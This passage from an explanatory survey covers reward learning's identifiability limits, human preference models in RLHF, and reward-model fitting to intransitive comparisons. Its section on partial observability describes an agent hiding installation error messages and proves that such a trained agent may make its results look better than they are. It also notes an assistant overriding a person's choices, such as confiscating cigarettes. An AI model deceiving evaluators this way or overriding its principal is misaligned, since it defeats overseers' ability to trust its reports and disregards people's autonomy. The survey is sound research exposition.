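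2. A short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, one that fits but says nothing useful about what the person wants. One example is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another is a greedy planner, which takes whatever action pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for everything the person does and 0 for everything else. Reversing the signs of both the greedy planner and its reward function gives a third.
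3. These degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are close to the simplest pairs that fit.
4. Now take the pair that describes the person correctly. Reversing its planner and its reward function adds only two minus signs, so the exact opposite of what the person wants is part of a pair that is about as simple as the truth.

### How much the simplicity theorem proves

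A degenerate pair can be close to the simplest and still be much less probable than the true pair. A standard way to favour simple explanations is to halve an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit in its program. If the true pair took 1,000,000 bits and a degenerate pair took 1,000,020, their complexity would be similar, but the learner would favour the true pair by about a million to one. To show that favouring simplicity misleads the learner, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the true pair to be much more complex than the simplest pair. They conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally.

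They mainly argue that the true pair must contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A correct planner would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

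This shows that the true pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If the shortest program that reproduces Maria's behaviour works by representing what she wants and then computing how she pursues it, the true pair is the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain that program, are slightly longer. Nobody has shown that the shortest program works this way, and there is reason to doubt it, because the program might instead simulate a brain with many interacting parts, none of which corresponds neatly to a reward function.

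The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Two minus signs add at most a few bits to a program, and which pair needs them depends on convention. Control engineers often write programs that minimise a cost function, while reinforcement learning researchers write programs that maximise a reward, and neither kind is longer than the other.

The measure of simplicity matters too. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that a rigged language could express the true pair as the single symbol 0. Their result applies to languages where basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, take little code. They also consider penalising slow programs. This could count against the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy. Demanding a simple reward function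 or a simple planner doesn't help either, since zero is a very simple reward function and the greedy planner is a very simple planner. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

A richer prior could do better. We have biological reasons to expect that people seek food and avoid pain, so a learner that started from such facts would give little weight to a perverse Maria. Evidence from inside the mind might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and call because she estimates from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob and call because she estimates from his confidence that she will lose. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which it was, provided they knew which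 internal variable stood for the cards and which for Bob's confidence. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern a learner that has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

### Stipulating what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about the reward function or the planner, which researchers cannot get from observation alone. A researcher might assume that social security numbers have no bearing on what chocolate is worth, so any influence they have is a mistake. For Maria, a researcher might assume that choices she regularly regrets are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think people already share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

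Such an assumption can also give an assistant a reason to interfere. An appendix to their paper shows that an assistant maximising the reward of an imperfectly rational person can gain by overriding that person's choices. If the assistant decides that Maria's smoking is a mistake, it may do best by taking her cigarettes away, and their formalism gives no weight to her right to decide for herself.

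Economists face a similar problem with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. One option is to assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. For Maria, this rules out the possibility that she smokes because she underestimates the risk of cancer. When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer beliefs from choices, given some restrictions on what those beliefs might be. For example, they can do this for a player who is serving, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.

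Other researchers assume that the mistakes come from a particular source. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that attention is costly and that people otherwise choose as well as they can. It derives inequalities that hold exactly when some combination of utilities and attention costs explains the behaviour. The data can therefore refute the assumption, but if they don't, every combination that satisfies the inequalities remains possible.

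*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film recommendation service. If we assume only that the user's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, we can learn which choice is best for her, but not how much better it is than the others. If we assume instead that her choices settle into a softmax rule with a known noise level, we can also learn the values of the choices, up to a constant added to all of them.

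Mistakes can even help us learn what a person values, if we know their pattern. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows us which one it is.

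### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known rewards

Researchers can try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planner on tasks where they knew the reward, then used that network to infer the reward in other tasks. Their second method needed no known rewards. It started with a network that imitated an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

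They tested both methods on 12 simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted the future inconsistently, and only one of them foresaw its own temptations. One looked only a few steps ahead, and two overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. When the method used known rewards, 7,000 of the demonstrations came with the reward, and the learner had to infer it for the other 1,000.

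The scores below show how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred reward.

| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume softmax choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
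| Learn them together without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume optimal choices, with an exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner gave the best averages overall, but this is weaker evidence for learning systematic biases than it seems, because assuming optimal choices did just as well on the six noise-free demonstrators, five of which were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, even if it takes an odd route.

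They concluded that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. The exact planner reached 96% on noise-free demonstrators, which supports this conclusion, but 48% on noisy ones, which does not. The best method therefore depends on what kind of mistakes people make.

The 3% result illustrates the first theorem. The learner had no known rewards and no reason to think the demonstrator was competent. It recovered almost none of the optimal demonstrator's reward, yet it predicted that demonstrator's moves in new grids with 72% accuracy. The version that started near optimal recovered over 88% of the reward but predicted only 64% of the moves. Both versions learned from the same kind of demonstrations, so better predictions of behaviour did not indicate a better reward function.

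Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, this matched or beat, for every demonstrator, the method that learned the planner from known rewards. They also trained the network on 1,280 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward.

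In other tests, the demonstrator reached for the wrong place, sometimes the mirror image of the goal. The method still led to near-optimal policies as long as each wrong place corresponded to a single goal. Known rewards can therefore distinguish a perverse planner from a rational one, but they can't help with an indifferent demonstrator that makes the same movement whatever its goal.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. This average is the true reward only if the behaviour is enough to identify that reward. The proof also requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

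That condition is hard to meet with real people. Both experiments used simulated demonstrators whose rewards the researchers had written. A researcher can tell Maria to win at chess, but she may also want to finish early, and her biases in chess may differ from her biases about smoking. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Training on smokers would avoid this difference between tasks, but someone would have to label each smoker's true reward, and those labels would themselves be normative assumptions.

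### How wrong the assumed decision rule can be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it helps to know which inaccuracies are harmless. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that assumes one decision rule while the person follows another, and ask when the inferred reward is still guaranteed to be good enough.

If the aim is to find the best policy, the softmax rule can tolerate a bias that makes people occasionally make mistakes, but not one strong enough to change what they usually do. For people who take every action at least occasionally, the rule works if and only if they take the best action most often. How they divide their other choices doesn't matter. Suppose Maria would be better off not smoking. The learner will infer this correctly if she smokes on three evenings in ten, but if she smokes on seven, it will conclude that smoking is best for her.

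If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong noise level. If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless, even when the aim is only to find the best policy. These results are about guarantees for every possible reward function, so a learner with the wrong assumption can still do well in particular cases, as the 87% for noise-free demonstrators shows.

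Skalse and Abate also prove that, under any decision rule that varies continuously with the reward, people with opposite rewards can behave almost identically. For example, someone with a tiny preference for smoking and someone with a tiny preference against it would both smoke about half the time. The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent to everything. Skalse and Abate think such people are unlikely, so this result is less worrying than the errors caused by a slightly wrong discount factor. They also report that, in experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

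### Whether there is a fact about what Maria wants

On one view, Maria has definite preferences that her behaviour does not reveal. A scientist who understood her brain well enough could find out whether she smokes because she values it or because she fails to act on what she values. Similarly, someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning could tell whether she wanted money or Bob. A normative assumption is then a hypothesis that may be false. For example, the rule that regretted choices are mistakes would be wrong about a smoker who enjoys every cigarette and feels guilty only because her family disapproves.

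On the other view, where to draw the line between what people want and the mistakes they make is partly a decision. Suppose the scientist finds one process in Maria's brain that craves nicotine and another that worries about cancer. Calling the worry her preference and the craving a bias requires a judgement that a brain scan can't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their first theorem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. They also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which some people changed their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument. This suggests that a learner trained on people's judgements of rationality would partly be learning about the people who made them. It doesn't prove that there is no fact to find, since people disagree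 about many factual questions too.

On either view, we can reject the perverse planner, because everything else we know about people counts against it. The views differ over the craving. If there is a hidden fact about what Maria prefers, researchers should look for better evidence and treat a wrong assumption as an error to correct. If the assumption partly settles what she prefers, then at some point evidence can no longer answer the question and someone has to choose. Maria has the best claim to do so, although her answer may depend on when and how she is asked.

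## Comparisons of two stretches of behaviour, and what the judge has in mind

Researchers can also ask people to judge an agent's behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did with pairs of video clips. The learner still needs an observation model, because a judge may prefer a clip either for what the agent gained in it or for how well the agent acted.

### Gains and decisions

According to *SP3O* (2026), a paper on training agents from such comparisons, most work assumes that judges compare clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip. The chance that a judge chooses a clip is then the logistic function applied to its partial return minus the other clip's.

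Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed a different model in 2022, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They suggest that judges go by regret, or how far a clip fell short of the best available decisions. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V(start) − (reward collected in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most that the agent could collect from that point onwards. The chance of choosing a clip is the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

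Suppose a delivery van is on a long street, four squares from its destination. The van loses 1 point for each move, and reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the task. A coin worth 1 point lies two squares behind the van. In one clip, the van goes back two squares and picks up the coin. In the other, it drives two squares towards the destination. At the start, the most the van can earn is 50 − 4 = 46 points.

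| Clip | Collected in the clip | Most it can still earn | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the coin | −1 | 44 | 43 | 3 |
| Towards the destination | −2 | 48 | 46 | 0 |

Two judges have the same reward function. The one who compares clips by partial return picks the coin clip 73.1% of the time, while the one who compares them by regret picks the other clip 95.3% of the time.

If outcomes are uncertain, regret compares the average result of the action taken with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but still has some regret, because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

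The two models predict the same preferences when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They therefore differ little when a judge compares two complete chatbot answers. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the difference matters again when people judge unfinished reasoning, because they consider where it is likely to lead.

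### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that fits unlimited comparisons of all possible clips has the same best policies as the true one. This is a weaker requirement than recovering the reward function itself. They prove that the regret model is identifiable in this sense.

The proof relies on regret being zero for a clip without mistakes and positive for every other clip. Unlimited comparisons put all the clips in order, with those without mistakes at the top. These top clips show every optimal action in each state, which is enough to work out all the optimal policies. The proof uses only this order, so it also covers a judge who always picks the clip with less regret.

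Such a judge reveals more about the reward than an optimal expert does. A reward of zero for everything fits any expert's behaviour, but it would make the judge indifferent between any two clips.

If we know how noisy the judge's choices are, we can also work out from the comparisons how far each action falls short of the best one. But these shortfalls are the same under the taxi driver's plain and shaped rewards, so a judge who went by regret would give the same answers under both. As with a softmax expert, one number per state remains undetermined.

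Knox and colleagues show that the partial return model can fail to identify the best policies in three settings:

- The judge never makes a mistake. The choices then reveal only the order of the partial returns. If a gamble has even odds of winning some amount or losing 10, the judge prefers winning to abstaining and abstaining to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.
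- Each clip shows a single step. The discount factor then has no effect on the choices, so they can't reveal it.
- The task can last for different lengths of time.

The van's task is of this last kind. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every move. Each clip contains two moves, so both partial returns rise by 4 and the judge's choices stay the same. But the reward for each move is now 1 instead of −1, so the best policy is to drive around forever and never make the delivery. A learner could not work out which of these rewards is right from any number of comparisons between clips of equal length.

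A constant like this was harmless for the taxi driver, who never stops working. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often make every task last a fixed time. Another remedy is to include pairs in which one clip reaches the destination early. The clips then contain different numbers of moves, so the constant no longer cancels out.

### A wrong model that fits perfectly

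Suppose the judge compares stretches of behaviour by regret, but the learner assumes the judge compares them by partial return. The learner can still fit every answer exactly by setting each action's reward to its optimal advantage, which is the negative of its regret. The wrong assumption therefore can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that an agent which maximises this mistaken reward still learns an optimal policy. That holds only in the original environment. On the van's street, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. If roadworks block the street and the way round begins with a move away, the learned reward totals 0 for pushing against the barrier for ever and −2 for the detour, so the van stays at the barrier. Under the true reward, each push gets −1, and the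 van should take the detour.

Researchers therefore can't discover which model people follow just by fitting both to the same answers. They also need to know the reward.

### Which model fits people's answers

Knox and colleagues solved this problem by teaching people the reward. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. Either one ended the game. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin added 1, and a roadblock took away 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars and told participants to make as much money as possible.

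After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They then tested how well each model predicted held-out answers, using the taught reward and fitting only its scale. The score was the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the actual answer, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual answer. Regret was the better model, but it left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

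A further test supports the idea that people look beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 for both differences with enough data to test.

The learned rewards differed less than one might expect. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model with small samples of the answers, but both always did with large samples. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs purely to help the partial return model, and without those pairs that model did worse than a van that moved at random.

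The game suited this test because everyone knew what the van was for and what each event was worth. The results are weaker evidence about judges who are still working out what they value. Even so, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites them as a reason not to use partial return when generating artificial preferences.

### What the judge expects to happen next

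The regret model assumes that the judge imagines the agent acting perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question this and replace the perfect agent in the formula with the agent the judge has in mind. In their experiment, priming human judges' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed the judges' preferences.

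One of their examples is a car that can take either a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A judge may prefer the long road because they dread a crash or because they doubt the driver. Suppose the short road saves 2 and the judge picks the long road 73.1% of the time. The expected loss from a crash must then be 3. The judge may put the loss at 300 and the chance of a crash at 1%, or the loss at 30 and the chance at 10%. More comparisons of the same two roads cannot separate these explanations.

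*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a related model, in which people judge a clip by the rewards within it plus the rewards they anticipate after it. All these models make the learner's task harder than partial return does, because the judge's expectations also affect the answer.

### Changing the judge to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people conform to a preference model instead of looking for one that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in three ways in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (latest version April 2026), mostly with the same delivery game.

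Researchers have tried three ways of encouraging people to judge clips by partial return or by regret. In one, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them feedback on practice pairs. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

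In one follow-up, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different rewards. In another, the van could enter tunnels that moved it to a random place. With this randomness, regret no longer equals the change in expected return, which rises when the van gets lucky. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore wrote a separate question for the change in expected return: "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

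The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the intended rule in the control group and in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| What changed | Intended rule | Control | Influenced | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Quantity displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
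| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

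When no one tried to influence them, people gave answers that matched regret better than partial return in all four experiments that compared the two. This result supports the earlier study, and it meant there was less room to move answers closer to regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also think that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired participants. Those trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return.

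By the measure that Knox and colleagues had used, the question worded to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return moved them significantly towards judging by regret instead.

The groups had about 40 people each in the display experiment, but only nine or ten in most of the others. Many participants also failed the comprehension checks, including 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment. In the first training experiment, the researchers excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group and nine of the 19 trained on partial return, but only one of the 11 trained on regret. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

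### Better measurement or expected answers

When people were influenced to follow a model, their answers fitted it more closely and usually produced a better reward function. In most of the experiments, a learner that assumed the intended rule reached near-optimal behaviour more often with the influenced group's answers than with the control group's. The participants had learned the true reward beforehand, so this is evidence of better measurement.

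The exception was training people on partial return in the delivery game. Their answers matched the rule much more often, but the learner did poorly with them because most of the pairs were clips of equal length, which could not fix the constant that determines whether the van should ever arrive. A judge can therefore follow a model almost perfectly and still not provide the information the learner needs. Performance improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one clip reached the destination early.

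Outside an experiment, researchers don't know the true reward, so a close fit to the judges' choices is poor evidence that they have learned what people want. If they trained judges to pick whichever clip had more blue, a model based on blueness would fit those choices closely.

People's opinions of the rules help separate these cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People trained on regret seem mostly to have become more consistent in applying a standard they already accepted. People trained on partial return often gave the answer the rule required rather than the one they would have chosen.

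The partial return answers are still informative, as long as the learner treats them as answers to a clear question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and not as overall preferences. But it would be a mistake to train people to follow a model and then cite their answers as evidence that people naturally follow it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking both kinds of question, since answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. On the van's street, the two together could identify the reward completely if the researchers compared single moves and knew how noisy the answers were. The partial return answers would leave only one thing unknown, a constant added to the reward for every move. The regret answers would determine this constant, because it changes how much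 worse a detour is than the direct route.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

All the judges discussed so far saw everything the agent did, but someone judging an AI agent that installs software may see only a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what such a judge's choices can reveal. They assume that, for each of two logs, the judge averages the return (the total of the rewards, discounted if necessary) over the histories that could have produced it, weighting each history by how probable it seems, and then compares the two averages.

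Let G be a column vector listing the return of every possible history. Let B be a matrix with a row for each log and a column for each history, where each entry is the probability the judge gives to that history after reading that log. The product BG lists the return the judge expects from each log. The probability that the judge prefers one log to another is the logistic function of β times the difference between their entries in BG, where β is the judge's sensitivity.

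If the judge sees everything, every log corresponds to one history and BG equals G. If β is also known, unlimited choices determine all the returns up to a constant. This constant is harmless because Lang and colleagues assume every history has the same length.

If the judge sees only part of what happened, the choices determine only BG, up to a constant. If a change G′ to the returns satisfies BG′ = 0, the judge would make the same choices whether the true returns were G or G + G′. The set of all such changes is called the kernel of B, written ker B.

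Not every change in this set is possible, because a history's return has to be the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. Lang and colleagues write this sum as ΓR, where R lists the reward for each state and Γ records how often each history visits each state, with any discounting. The changes that some reward function could produce form the image of Γ, written im Γ. Apart from the constant, the choices therefore leave undetermined exactly

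ker B ∩ im Γ,

which contains the changes that average out to zero on every log and that some reward function could produce. The ambiguity vanishes when the only such change is zero.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The agent can choose to hide any error messages. A successful installation produces no errors, so its log looks the same either way. Suppose the judge sees this log and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent had chosen to hide errors, so the relevant row of B contains 0.8 and 0.2. If success is worth 10 with or without hiding, the average is 10. The average is also 10 if success is worth 0 without hiding and 50 with it, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10. No other log separates the two kinds of success, so no comparison can rule out the second reward function.

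Under that reward function, the best policy is always to hide errors. This ambiguity is therefore more serious than potential shaping, which never changes the best policy in the environment where the data came from.

In another example the ambiguity vanishes even though two histories still produce the same log. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. If the NumPy installation succeeds quietly, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. Suppose Python is worth 1, NumPy 5 and a failed attempt −1, and set the return for doing nothing to 0. The judge can recognise two other histories from their logs:

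- trying NumPy without Python, which fails and has a return of −1
- installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, which has a return of 1 − 1 = 0.

The difference between these returns shows that Python is worth 1, so stopping after Python must have a return of 1. If the judge thinks the ambiguous log is equally likely to have come from either history, it seems worth 3.5 to them. The quiet success must then have a return of 6, because 6 and 1 average to 3.5. The learner can infer this because the same rewards contribute to several histories.

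### What knowing the judge's beliefs adds

The last step of that calculation used the judge's 50% belief. A learner that wrongly assumed the judge saw everything would conclude that both histories were worth 3.5. More data would make it more confident, because the log looks worth 3.5 to the judge. Lang and colleagues prove that if an agent trained on such returns settles on a policy worse than the best one, it must be making its results look better than they are, sacrificing too much to show that they are good, or both.

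Lang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learner in four simulated settings, two for each example. The learner that ignored the judge's partial view chose the wrong action every time, while the learner that knew the judge's beliefs chose the right action in three settings. One of those three was in the CUDA example, where the returns are ambiguous, and they attributed that success to luck.

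A learner doesn't need to know the judge's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the ambiguity vanishes, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred returns. How small the errors in the beliefs must be depends on the case. If the learner assumes a 60% chance of quiet success instead of the true 50%, it infers a return of 5.2 instead of 6. If the judge gives quiet success only a 1% chance, the log seems worth 1.05 to them, and a learner that assumes 2% infers a return of 3.5 instead of 6. The judge's choices barely depend on the return from quiet success in this case, so even a tiny error about their beliefs greatly changes the inferred return.

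The learner can't work out what the judge believes from the choices alone. The 3.5 fits either a 50% chance of a history worth 6 or a 25% chance of one worth 11. The same difficulty arose with Maria's preferences and her mistakes. Lang and colleagues add that a judge's beliefs depend on what the judge expects the agent to do, which may differ from person to person, and that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system. They suggest modelling only judges' beliefs about the features that matter to them.

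Showing the judge more may be easier. If researchers displayed the agent's commands as well as the log for some of the CUDA installations, the two kinds of success would have separate rows in B, and the judge's choices would reveal the value of each.

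## A reward model fitted to comparisons that no single score produced

Every judge discussed so far had a reward function, and the problem was how to recover it. Engineers who train a reward model on a large set of comparisons often can't assume that such a function exists. The choices may come from dozens of contractors with different tastes, or from an AI system that imitates them, and perhaps no single set of scores produced them all. Pukdee and colleagues therefore ask what comparisons determine without any theory of whoever made them.

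Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. With unlimited records, a learner could identify the probability of each choice, but only for the pairs that appear in the data. To predict the choice in a missing pair, or to replace the probabilities with scores, the learner has to assume that the pairs are related.

### When a score exists

Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of records in which the prompt is x, the winner is y and the loser is y′. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the choice probabilities if and only if some positive function h satisfies

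P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair in the data. The left-hand side is the odds that y beats y′. So each response must have a number of its own, and dividing one number by another must give the right odds for every pair. The score is the natural logarithm of h.

A single set of scores can fit comparisons among three answers only if the log odds of A over B and of B over C add up to those of A over C. This condition constrains the comparisons only when they form a loop, as these do. If they form a chain, we can set each answer's score from its neighbour's, so some set of scores always fits (as long as neither answer in a pair wins every time). The number of loops grows quickly with the number of answers. Fang and colleagues note that n options have n(n − 1)/2 separate choice probabilities but only n − 1 free scores, so ten answers have 45 probabilities and nine free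 scores.

Many chatbot datasets could not reveal a violation within a single prompt. Two answers are too few to form a cycle, and a contractor who ranks four answers, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did, can't produce one either, because a ranking puts the answers in a single order. A violation can appear only if people compare three or more answers to the same prompt pair by pair, if researchers pool several people's rankings, or if a network's shared parameters tie different prompts together.

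Drawing winners and losers independently guarantees that a score exists. Suppose a team generates good answers from one source and bad answers from another, pairs them at random, and labels the good one as the winner. Answer A makes up 60% of the good source and 20% of the bad one, B makes up 30% of each, and C makes up 10% and 50%. A beats B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of records and loses to B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so the odds are 3 to 1. The function h is each answer's share of the good source divided by its share of the bad one, which gives 3 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C. The ratios of these values match the odds for all three pairs, even though nobody judged any particular pair of answers. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the score measures how much anyone values a response.

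Conversely, any choice probabilities that fit a score could have come from independent draws of this kind, although the real data may have been produced differently. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence between winners and losers as a warning sign. Such dependence arises, for example, when someone writes the winning answer by editing the losing one.

### The closest score

Engineers rarely check this condition before training. To see what training approaches when no score fits, take one pair in which people choose A with probability p and the model predicts q. The average training loss for that pair is

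−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. Any other prediction adds

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Over the whole dataset, the loss is a constant plus the sum of w × D(p, q), where w is the share of comparisons that involve that pair. Training therefore approaches the score whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities, and pairs that appear more often count for more. If some score fits exactly, every D can be zero and training finds it. If none does, the limit is the best-fitting score, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter.

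When every response has its own score, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. This follows from setting the slope of the loss to zero.

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. Each choice has log odds of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three add up to 3 ln 2. If the log odds were differences between scores, they would add up to zero, so no set of scores fits these choices exactly. The scores the learner approaches depend on how often people compare C with A.

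| C–A comparisons, relative to each other pair | Gap between A and B, and between B and C | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 80% |
| Half as many | 0.17 | 58% |
| Equally many | 0 | 50% |
| Twice as many | −0.13 | 43% |

People's preferences are the same in every row, including a true chance of 33% that A beats C, yet the ranking goes from A over B over C, to a tie, to C over B over A. An engineer who chooses which pairs to ask about can therefore determine the winner unintentionally.

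The first row is the most misleading, because the scores fit every comparison in the data perfectly but are badly wrong about the missing pair. Chatbot leaderboards rely on this kind of inference about missing pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, uses transitivity to rank chatbots that have never been compared directly.

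In the third row, each answer wins half its comparisons, so the best fit gives them all equal scores. People who tossed a coin for every pair would produce the same scores and the same training loss, since predicting 50% gives a loss of ln 2 per comparison whatever people choose. An engineer would have to count the votes for each pair to see that the people in the third row have clear preferences.

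When every pair of answers is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate, or Borda count, which matters when users disagree.

### The same score from different choices

Pukdee and colleagues tested this account on artificial data with 16 possible responses. They generated choices from a known score that ranged between −1 and 1, then made a second version by adding cycles. To add a cycle among three responses a, b and c, they shifted some wins towards a over b, b over c and c over a. Each response gained as many wins as it lost, so the best-fitting score did not change. They trained the same kind of small neural network on each version. The table shows the typical error in the fitted scores and the average error in the predicted choice probabilities.

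| Comparisons | Score error, no cycles | Score error, cycles | Probability error, no cycles | Probability error, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores approached the same limit in both versions, and the gap between 0.098 and 0.073 means little with only five runs. The error in the predicted probabilities fell to 0.028 without cycles but only to 0.066 with them. More data might have reduced the second error slightly, but could not have removed the part caused by the cycles. A learner can therefore converge reliably on a score and still be wrong about what people would choose.

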